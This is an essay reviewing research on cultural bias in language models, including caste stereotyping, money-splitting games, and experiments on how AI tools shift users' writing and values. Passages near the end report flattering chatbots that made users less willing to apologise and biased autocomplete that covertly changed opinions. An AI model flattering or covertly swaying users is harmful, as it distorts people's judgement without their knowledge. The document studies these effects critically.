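Some stereotypes are so obvious that a user would laugh at them. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade". Advice that assumes an Indian daughter will put her parents first is harder to notice as a stereotype, because it would be right for many Indian daughters.

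Even a model with perfectly accurate knowledge of a country could stereotype people in this way if it based its advice to individuals on what most people there would do. Suppose that 60% of eldest children in the country would stay with their parents and 40% would take the job abroad. The best guess about any one of them is that they would stay. If the model turns this guess into advice, it tells all of them to stay, including the 40% who would rather go.

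The models' uneven knowledge adds to the problem. Naming a country could bring religion into an answer where it hardly matters, while the answer still leaves out a small rule about how to refuse an uncle politely.

A country name is more useful as information about the other people in the story than about the person asking. If the eldest child writes "I am from India and I want to take the job", the name can help the model predict how the parents and extended family will react, and how best to tell them. It adds very little information about what the child wants, which the child has already stated. If the country changed, a model that adapts well would change its prediction of the family's reaction, but would change its recommendation only as far as that reaction alters the child's options.

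Users can separate prediction from advice by first asking how people in their parents' position would probably see the offer, and then asking what to do. Asking for a prediction worked better than any other cue for three of the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. The user would still have to correct the prediction, since the model has never met the parents.

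## Tests in which the model itself decides

An eldest child can correct a model's poor prediction because the child knows the parents. The child loses this safeguard when the model decides for the child, as a delegate, or judges the child, as an assessor. Researchers test models as delegates mostly with simple games about money, and as assessors by giving them descriptions of people that differ in a single detail.

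### Dividing money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) makes an offer, and if the second (the responder) rejects it, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it. People rarely play like this. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites experiments in which proposers typically offered 40 to 50%, and *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that responders often reject offers below 20%.

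A player's offer in the ultimatum game reflects both generosity and a guess about what the other player will accept. In the dictator game the other player can't refuse, so the difference between the amounts a player offers in the two games gives some idea of how much of the ultimatum offer is caution.

Most of the early experiments took place in industrialised countries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who later co-wrote the review that introduced the term "WEIRD", organised ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. He and his colleagues reported in 2001 that average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The usual average in industrialised countries lies between these figures, so neither a stingy offer nor a very generous one is a sign of Western values.

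Araujo and Uhlig had six models propose how to split $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The table shows each model's average offer across all conditions. The last column, calculated from the paper's regression results, estimates what the model would tell a person to offer another person out of $10.

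| Model | Average offer | Advice to a person dividing $10 with another person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | close to 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 83% |

Neither GPT-5 mini nor the smallest Llama model would be much use as a delegate. A user who followed GPT-5 mini's advice would offer about 35 cents, which most people would probably turn down, leaving the user with nothing. A user who followed the smallest Llama model's advice would give away more than $8.

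Some models divided money very differently depending on their role. Llama 3.3 70B gave away almost everything when it played for itself against another AI, but kept most of the money when it advised a person. A model has no use for $10, so its choices "for itself" may be a poor guide to how it would handle a user's money. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the total rose, while the share GPT-5 mini offered hardly changed. Five of the six were open models that ran on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

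Polachek and colleagues tested better-known models and compared them with people outside the West. They repeated a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which 916 villagers in Northeast India played the ultimatum game for stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, played as proposers with the same instructions as the villagers and answered 150 times in each condition. The researchers added a dictator game and a stake of 200,000 rupees.

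Four models consistently offered more than the villagers, two offered less, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The villagers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, but only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so steadily. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. The other five apparently did not account for the threat of rejection, or were more generous without it for some other reason.

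DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the purely self-interested player of economic theory. It almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without being turned down.

Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers, so a model that offered more than the villagers may simply have responded less to that wording. Most models also offered more when Polachek and colleagues told them to decide as a human would, including some whose offers already exceeded the villagers'. If the models could predict how people play, this instruction should have brought their offers closer to the villagers', but it often moved them further away.

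Neither study shows a single Western pattern. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered much less than the villagers, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered more. The two Llama models, both from Meta, gave very different advice about the same $10. If the models shared a lean, those from the same company, trained on broadly similar text, should have behaved more alike. The value surveys found a shared lean on personal freedom and tolerance, but it does not seem to extend to sharing money.

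### Playing people from other countries

Models can also play these games as members of a particular society. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja had a model write profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga and the Hadza of Tanzania, covering their kinship, economy and values. They then told GPT-3.5 to respond as a typical member of each society. Its behaviour differed considerably between societies, was never purely selfish, and broadly resembled the results from human players where these existed. However, the researchers acknowledge that those results may have been in the model's training data. If so, it would have been reproducing how the Machiguenga played rather than inferring it from their way of life.

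Lotteries offer a more precise comparison. They are not social decisions, but an eldest child who considers a job abroad also has to weigh a risk. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used surveys from Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing in which people had chosen between safer and riskier lotteries. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to choose as that person would. They then estimated how cautious the real and simulated people were, using a standard formula for how much a reward x is worth to someone:

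U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payout, and a higher r means more caution. One of the Sydney lotteries paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. Someone with the real participants' average r of 0.42 would value this lottery the same as a guaranteed 7.3, while someone with GPT-4o's r of 1.387 would value it the same as a guaranteed 1.7.

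| City | Participants | r, real people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o portrayed people as more cautious than they were in all four cities. So did o1-mini, except in Hong Kong, where it portrayed them as bolder than they were. GPT-4o's error was largest in Sydney, where the errors should have been smallest if the models were most accurate about Western people. However, the surveys used different lotteries, and the Dhaka participants were all taxi drivers, so the fairest comparison is between Sydney and Hong Kong, where people faced the same odds. Each model's errors were about the same size in those two cities.

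Both models matched the real participants in Hong Kong and Nanjing less closely when prompted in Chinese than in English. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r was 0.357 in English and 0.951 in Chinese, compared with 0.130 for the real participants. As in the survey studies, prompting in the local language was not a reliable way to match local choices.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* extends this kind of simulation to 74 countries with a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey, which measures risk-taking, patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and punish unfairness. In one question, the respondent is lost and a stranger helps them at some expense. The respondent then decides whether to give the stranger a present and how expensive it should be. Eight models received each participant's age, gender, region and self-rated ability, then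 answered as that person, usually in the local language.

The researchers checked whether the models' answers rose and fell with those of people in each country. Averaged over the eight models, the correlation was positive in about 99% of countries for risk-taking and 92% for altruism, but in only 51% for trust, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o's correlation for trust was positive in 16 of the 74 countries, and in most of the others it tended to get wrong who was more trusting. For the much older GPT-3.5, the correlation for trust was positive in 63 countries.

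Even a tiny positive correlation counts as a success on this measure. It also compares people within the same country, such as young women and old men in Kenya, so a model could do well on it and still describe all Kenyans as more Western than they are. For a delegate, the failure on trust may matter more than a national bias. An agent that negotiates for someone has to judge how far that person would trust the other side, and a model can apparently infer very little about this from the person's age, gender and country.

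### What people accept from a delegate

A model that decides for a user could make the same choice the user would have made and still cause offence. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every possible division of £10, in £1 steps, in the dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half read that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the social norm rather than their private opinion.

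An equal split received the highest rating in both groups. But on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), people rated the model's equal split about 0.2 lower than a person's. They rated the model lower on eight of the eleven divisions, and the gap was larger when the division favoured the model's user than when it favoured the other player.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged whether it was appropriate to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it about as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They were more accepting of people who rejected a model's offer than of people who rejected a human's, though the difference was clear only when the offer gave the responder more than half. Rejecting £7 out of £10 makes little sense as a punishment for greed, so participants may have thought it more excusable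 to distrust a generous offer when it came from a model, or to be rude to a model.

Both samples were Western, and participants in the two countries judged different games, so the results can't be used to compare cultures. People might react quite differently to a model acting as an intermediary in societies where refusing an offer through an intermediary is a serious insult, or where intermediaries normally handle refusals.

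### The groups a fairness test leaves out

When a model assesses people rather than dividing money, researchers usually test it for bias by changing one detail. They give it the same job application twice, for instance with a man's name and then with a woman's, and compare the scores. This method detects bias only for the details that researchers think to change. They have mostly chosen race and gender, the categories most prominent in American debates. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, cite surveys that counted more than 380 papers on these two categories.

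An American test might treat the surnames of two Indian applicants as equivalent because both suggest the same ethnic group. In India, one surname may suggest a Brahmin, from the traditionally highest-ranking caste, and the other a Dalit, from the groups that higher castes once called "untouchable". A model could therefore pass every American test and still mark down the Dalit applicant. Caste is a hereditary ranking tied to occupation and maintained largely by marriage within the group. India's 1950 constitution abolished untouchability but not caste, which still affects education, jobs and, above all, marriage.

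Some evidence suggests that models have this kind of blind spot. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives models short stories that hint at someone's group through associated characteristics, then asks a question whose correct answer is that nobody can tell from the story. The bias score measures how far a model leans towards the stereotyped answer instead. For the open models, the average score for caste was 0.60, the highest of any category. Gender had the lowest scores, with several models near zero. Among the commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 for caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

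When the story did contain the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The model therefore relied on the stereotype mostly when it lacked information. Job application letters never contain everything an employer wants to know, so the stereotype could still affect how a model judges applicants.

The contrast between caste and gender fits the idea that developers have corrected the biases they test for, but it could also have arisen because the hints about caste were stronger than those about gender.

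Cruder tests give similar results. When researchers asked GPT-5 to complete "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit", and when they asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026). Across thousands of prompts, engineers and professors were given upper-caste surnames such as Sharma and Iyer. The first answer could reflect the fact that Dalits do much of India's sewage work, but no such fact supports the second. Requiring a model to fill in a blank also encourages stereotyped answers, as forced choices do in opinion surveys.

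In October 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation into caste bias in OpenAI's models. In the article's Italian edition, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, Christopher (2025) points out that India is the company's second-largest market. The neglect of caste is therefore hard to excuse by a lack of users there.

Peer-reviewed tests with more varied tasks found bias in the same direction. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan et al., 2025) found that bias scores rose markedly when dominant castes were compared with Dalits and with Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional classes. *FairI Tales* (2025) used 20,000 hand-checked scenario templates to test 14 models on three kinds of task, including judging people. The models showed strong negative biases against marginalised Indian groups. Asking them to explain their decisions did not solve the problem, which should worry institutions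 that rely on a model's written reasons as a safeguard.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports a pronounced skew towards dominant castes in China's DeepSeek-V3 as well as in GPT-4o, so the bias is not specific to American developers either.

Caste prejudice is not a Western value, and the models presumably learned it from text by and about Indians. Any Western influence would lie in which prejudices developers looked for and removed. A model could therefore be too individualist when an Indian user asks about marriage and too hierarchical when it scores the same user's job application. Making it more "Indian" might improve the marriage advice but worsen the scoring.

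### A matchmaker that predicts prejudice

Caste matters most in marriage, and Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how models judge potential matches in *Sima AIunty*. They took 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, one for each combination of five castes and five income levels. Five models rated each profile from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, taking the viewpoint of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

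Matches within a caste got the best ratings, up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the two castes got further apart in the traditional order. From a Dalit man's viewpoint, for example, GPT-5-nano gave Shudra women an average of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. Dalit candidates also received an additional penalty. Ratings fell most steeply in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a small Qwen model gave nearly everyone similar scores. BharatGPT, which its developers had adapted for India, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

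The prompt specified both the caste and the traditional family, so these ratings are not default judgements. Social acceptance is also a question of fact. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, and some inter-caste couples face violence. A model that predicted every family would welcome such a match would be wrong and could put someone in danger.

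But a matrimonial site that used the ratings to rank candidates would show fewer Dalits to Brahmins, because the model predicts that Brahmin families will object. Those families would then have fewer occasions to change their minds. A prediction that is useful in advice to one person can become a barrier when an assessor applies it to everybody, even if it is accurate. A benchmark that rewards models for matching local opinion would therefore give a good score to a model that discriminates in this way.

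### Who appears in the story

To look for a subtler kind of bias, Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and funerals in four Indian states, then compared the characters' castes and religions with census figures. Half of the prompts asked the model to include caste where relevant. In birth stories, the "general" castes, which fall outside India's affirmative action programmes, had a share of characters that exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In funeral stories for Uttar Pradesh, the excess was 57 points.

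The researchers also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This sometimes removed the excess and sometimes overcorrected. In the more varied stories about Odisha, the model often described people only as "tribal", without naming a tribe. It made up 18% of the caste names in its stories about that state.

Weddings produced a surprise. Marriages between castes were much more common in the stories than in real life, apparently because the model chose the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If p is each group's share of the population, the chance that two randomly chosen partners belong to different groups is:

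chance of a mixed couple = Σ p(1 − p)

With invented shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, this gives 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64, so nearly two-thirds of couples would be mixed. The results largely fit this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about Indian weddings as if caste were no obstacle, while the models in the matchmaking test treated it as a serious one. The two tests differed in both model and task. A wedding story is likely to end happily, while a prompt about a traditional family is likely to produce objections from the relatives.

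Religion followed a similar pattern, but asking for variety helped less than it did with caste. Hindus were over-represented in all four states and for all three occasions, while Muslims, about 14% of India's population, hardly appeared. Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which a model favours the most probable continuation, so a group that is the majority in its training text almost completely dominates its output. If they are right, adding more text by and about minorities would not be enough to correct the imbalance.

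*IndiCASA* (2025), by G S and colleagues, tested several open models with 2,575 sentences about caste, gender, religion, disability and class in India, and found that bias about religion was generally lower than other kinds. The researchers think worldwide efforts to remove religious bias are the likely reason. This finding is compatible with the result from the stories, because *IndiCASA* measures stereotypes, while the stories show whether a group is left out. Training a model not to insult Muslims does not ensure that it will include them in stories about weddings.

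### The price of a life

The best-known result about a model's hidden preferences runs in an unexpected direction. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. From the choices they estimated how much value, U, a model placed on N units of each good X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

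The logarithm means that each additional life adds less value than the one before, and the numbers a and b differ between goods. To find an exchange rate, the researchers calculated how much of one good a model would treat as equal to a given amount of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 for two countries, while b is 0 for Country A and 0.69 for Country B. The two values are equal when ln(N of A) = ln(N of B) + 0.69, or when N of A is about twice N of B, so the model treats one life in B as worth about two in A.

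GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Although an American company made the model, this order is the reverse of what we would expect if models simply absorbed an American view of whose lives matter. When asked directly, GPT-4o may answer that it has no such preference.

GPT-4o could not abstain in these comparisons, and when Khan and colleagues later gave it a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. This is a strong reason not to describe the ranking as the model's real values. Some delegates and assessors cannot abstain, however, so the finding matters less for them. A system that ranks applications for emergency aid has to put somebody first, and a weak tendency that disappears when the model may decline could determine who gets help.

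The ranking could still have a Western origin. A model might favour people in poorer countries because much of its training text contains the argument, common among educated Westerners, that they deserve more help. Testing this would require comparing the exchange rates with answers from people in the same countries. Americans, Chinese and Pakistanis might each put their own compatriots first, and GPT-4o's order would then match only the Pakistanis' first choice.

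## Experiments on people who receive AI help

Unlike a model that decides for people or scores them, a model that advises them has an effect only if its lean changes what they write, value or choose. Dilemma audits measure only the advice, and a survey that asks people whether they followed a chatbot's advice can't show what they would have done without it. To find that out, researchers need experiments that randomly assign who gets the model's help.

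### Writing with suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a model's default affects people's own writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. The others saw GPT-4o's suggestions for continuing their sentence, up to ten words at a time, and could press tab to accept them.

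GPT-4o's first suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival, although the researchers had not told it to be Western.

With the suggestions, the average time per piece fell from 278 to 180 seconds (35%) for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds (30%) for Americans. The reductions did not differ significantly. In the abstract, the researchers report greater efficiency gains for Americans, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. They divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans.

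That calculation is misleading because much of a writer's speed doesn't come from the suggestions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone writes 0.20 words a second unaided and that each accepted suggestion adds 0.02. Someone who accepts two suggestions writes 0.24 words a second, or 0.12 per suggestion. Someone who accepts five writes 0.30, or 0.06 per suggestion. The suggestions look half as useful to the second writer, even though each one added the same amount of speed. So the study doesn't show that Indians benefited less from the tool.

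The evidence that writing styles converged is better. The researchers turned each piece into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. They measured how alike two pieces were by the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Across all pairings of an Indian's piece with an American's piece on the same topic, the average similarity was 0.48 when both wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions.

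This result alone could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both groups moved towards the same generic style. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared writers who received AI suggestions with unaided writers from the other country. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The shift towards American writing was greater, though neither effect was large.

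They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. For the emails to the boss, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the program's advantage over that guess. The researchers had chosen the email task to bring out values, such as deference to a superior, and the emails contained no food or festival that would reveal the writer's country.

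Emails asking for leave are mostly formulaic. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for them included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". If Indians and Americans both accept standard office phrases, their emails will look alike even if they see their bosses differently. The researchers examined the other three kinds of writing for cultural content but not the emails, so it is unclear whether the suggestions changed the reasons anyone gave for needing leave.

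In the pieces they did read, suggestions seemed to change the descriptions more than the choice of subject. An Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one who had suggestions wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without them. Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

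The study's only evidence of how Indians write unaided comes from those 24 people. The significance test for the similarity scores also treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote all the texts, so the result is less certain than it looks. An effect on writing also may not carry over to decisions. For example, the eldest child could accept every suggested word in a letter to the employer abroad and still turn down the job.

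### From words to opinions

Writing with a biased AI tool can change the writer's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public controversies, many of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. People whose tool favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The tool also shifted opinions more than reading a list of the same arguments beforehand did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of its users who accepted none of the suggestions.

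The other experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. Users' opinions again shifted towards the tool's side, while the control group's did not. Most users thought the tool was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

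The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings seem to work better on questions of fact. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants decided whether tissue samples came from patients with a disease, and a warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. They had a stated rule about the colour of the cells, so participants who took the warning seriously could check the AI's answer against the sample. Users can't check advice about the death penalty or a job offer abroad in this way. A notice that an assistant "may reflect Western values" might therefore do little good, even if every user read it.

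Williams-Ceci's tools were deliberately biased towards one side throughout. An ordinary model's default lean is usually weaker and more mixed. The experiments show that suggestions can shift writers' opinions without their noticing, but they don't show how far an ordinary model's lean would shift those opinions.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something closer to ordinary advice, because nobody told their chatbots to favour a side. They gave 200 American adults dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. In one, which resembles the eldest child's dilemma, a 23-year-old pays half of the family's rent and is the main carer for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but has signed a lease on a place two hours away.

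For each of three dilemmas, participants wrote advice to the person concerned and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

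The questionnaire gives four scores: openness to change (O), self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power (E), conservation, which covers tradition and security (C), and self-transcendence, which covers concern for others (T). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from these scores, so that someone who rates everything highly does not appear to hold every value strongly. They then combined the scores, weighting each by its number of questions:

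personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10

The personal focus score is positive when personal values outrank social ones. All the groups started slightly below zero. After the conversation, personal focus had risen more among participants who talked to an AI than among the readers, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are moderate effects, equal to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of participants' starting scores. After the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences from the readers had almost disappeared.

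The participants' ratings of self-enhancement rose, while their ratings of self-transcendence hardly changed. This suggests that ambition mattered more to them for a few minutes, but that they still cared about other people.

Rahman and colleagues connect the shift to the Western lean that other researchers have found in models' answers. It is suggestive that models from three companies produced a shift in the same direction, but the effort of discussing the dilemma could also explain it. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading and demanded more effort, and someone who has just reasoned through a hard problem with an attentive partner may feel more capable and ambitious, whoever the partner was. The study had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, which would have helped to settle this. The researchers also did not score whether participants' written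 advice favoured the personal or the social side, so participants may have given the 23-year-old much the same advice with or without a chatbot.

The all-American sample is a bigger problem here than in most psychology. Suppose Indians had also taken part. If the conversations made everyone more ambitious by the same amount, the difference between Indians and Americans would not change. If the conversations pulled people towards the model's own position, Indians who started further from it would move more, and the two countries would become more alike. If people discount advice that sounds foreign, Indians would move less. The American results are compatible with all three possibilities, and only the second would amount to a Western default spreading to other societies.

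### How long the effects last

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study in Hong Kong, found effects that were still present two weeks later. Its 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, chatted in Chinese and rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One was a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him.

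After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Both kinds of conversation used a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Doubao chatbot. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated the acts once more.

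| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the changes between the conversation and the follow-up were not statistically significant. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, its effect could also be confused with people's tendency to moderate an extreme rating when asked again. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses ruled this out, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for a more extreme view would have tested it more directly.

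The neutral conversations, which were about pets, did not change people's moral judgements. Because the topic was unrelated to those judgements, this result doesn't show whether ordinary advice about a father and son would change them, even when the chatbot has no instructions to persuade.

The effect lasted in Hong Kong but faded within the hour in the American study, probably in part because the Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to persuade people and the American ones were instructed not to. The researchers also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts again, so participants could draw on the arguments they had heard or simply remember their last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma and did not ask again about the one participants had discussed. Their participants might have given the 23-year-old the same advice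 two weeks later, long after their own values had returned to where they had been, because a judgement about a particular case may well outlast the change in priorities that produced it.

Even a brief effect can influence a real decision if the eldest child accepts the job an hour after the conversation, before the effect has faded. It should hardly matter if the child takes a month and consults five relatives, unless the child also goes back to the chatbot every evening. Regular use could make the effect build up, or people could get used to the chatbot's slant and ignore it. These experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because no participant came back for a second day of conversations.

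### Answers with reasons

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a group of people. Their 165 participants in Russia answered 18 "trolley"-style moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Others first heard the answers of people on a video call, six of whom were secretly working for the researchers. The rest heard an "AI", actually recordings in a robotic voice, give either bare answers or answers with a sentence or two of reasons.

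AI answers without reasons had the least influence. When the AI gave reasons, it swayed people about as much as the human group did, and their agreement with it seems to have been more sincere. Participants said their answers aloud and then entered them privately on a form. With the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons. People apparently went along with the group to avoid disapproval. The version with reasons is more realistic, since chatbots nearly always give reasons for their advice.

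Venerina and colleagues suggest that such changes of mind may last beyond the conversation, but they did not check later. Their study is also not evidence of a push towards Western values, because the paper is inconsistent about which way the scripted answers leaned. They describe the answers as deontological, meaning based on moral rules, but conclude that the AI moved Russians away from a deontological tradition.

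### Flattery and real quarrels

Participants in those studies judged other people's problems or imaginary ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own past. Each person chatted for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

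Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two or three times as large in two other experiments, where people imagined being in somebody else's conflict. People probably have firmer views about their own quarrels, so experiments with invented dilemmas may exaggerate how much advice influences them.

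The flattering chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial systems do, which makes it more realistic than a writing tool that argues for one side. But the comparison group used a chatbot that disapproved, so the gap between the groups could arise because flattery made people stubborn, because criticism made them sorry, or both. A neutral chatbot would have separated these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for developers who hope to settle whose values a model should follow by keeping it neutral.

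Users also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason its users saw less need to apologise.

Chatbot flattery favours whoever is asking, so its effect on a society would depend on who uses chatbots. If young people consult them more than their parents do, flattery alone could give the young an advantage in family arguments. An observer might mistake this for the spread of individualism, even though flattery is not a Western value.

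The study had only American participants, so it cannot show how flattery affects people elsewhere. In places where a quarrel with an uncle involves the whole extended family, people may apologise whatever a chatbot tells them, or they may have more to lose if they don't apologise.

### The missing experiment

To test whether a Western default changes what people elsewhere do, an experiment would need users from outside the West, a chatbot with its ordinary settings, decisions from the users' own lives, and a follow-up on what they did. Nobody seems to have run a trial with all four.

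| Study | Users outside the West | Ordinary chatbot | Own decision | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | India | Yes, as autocomplete | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Nearly, but told not to recommend | No | Next task only |
| Teng and colleagues | Hong Kong | No, told to persuade | No | Two weeks |
| Venerina and colleagues | Russia | No, recordings | No | No |
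| Cheng and colleagues | No | Nearly, as flattering as commercial systems | Own past conflict, intentions only | No |

Researchers could recruit adults in India who have to make a decision about family or work within the next month, and record which way each person is leaning and what their relatives want. They would then randomly assign each person to discuss the decision with an ordinary chatbot, discuss it with the same chatbot instructed to give the family's view equal space, or spend the same time writing about it alone. Three months later, they would ask everyone what they did. They would need to repeat the trial in a country such as the United States to distinguish a Western lean from encouragement that affects everyone alike.

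The trial would have to be large. Suppose that without a chatbot a share p of people choose what they personally want over what the family wants, and with one a share q do. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If p is 50% and q is 60%, n is about 384 people per group. Three groups in each of two countries would need roughly 2,300 people, plus extra to cover those who drop out before the follow-up. Showing that the effect is larger in one country than in the other would take even more. University researchers would find this expensive, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit enough people without much trouble.

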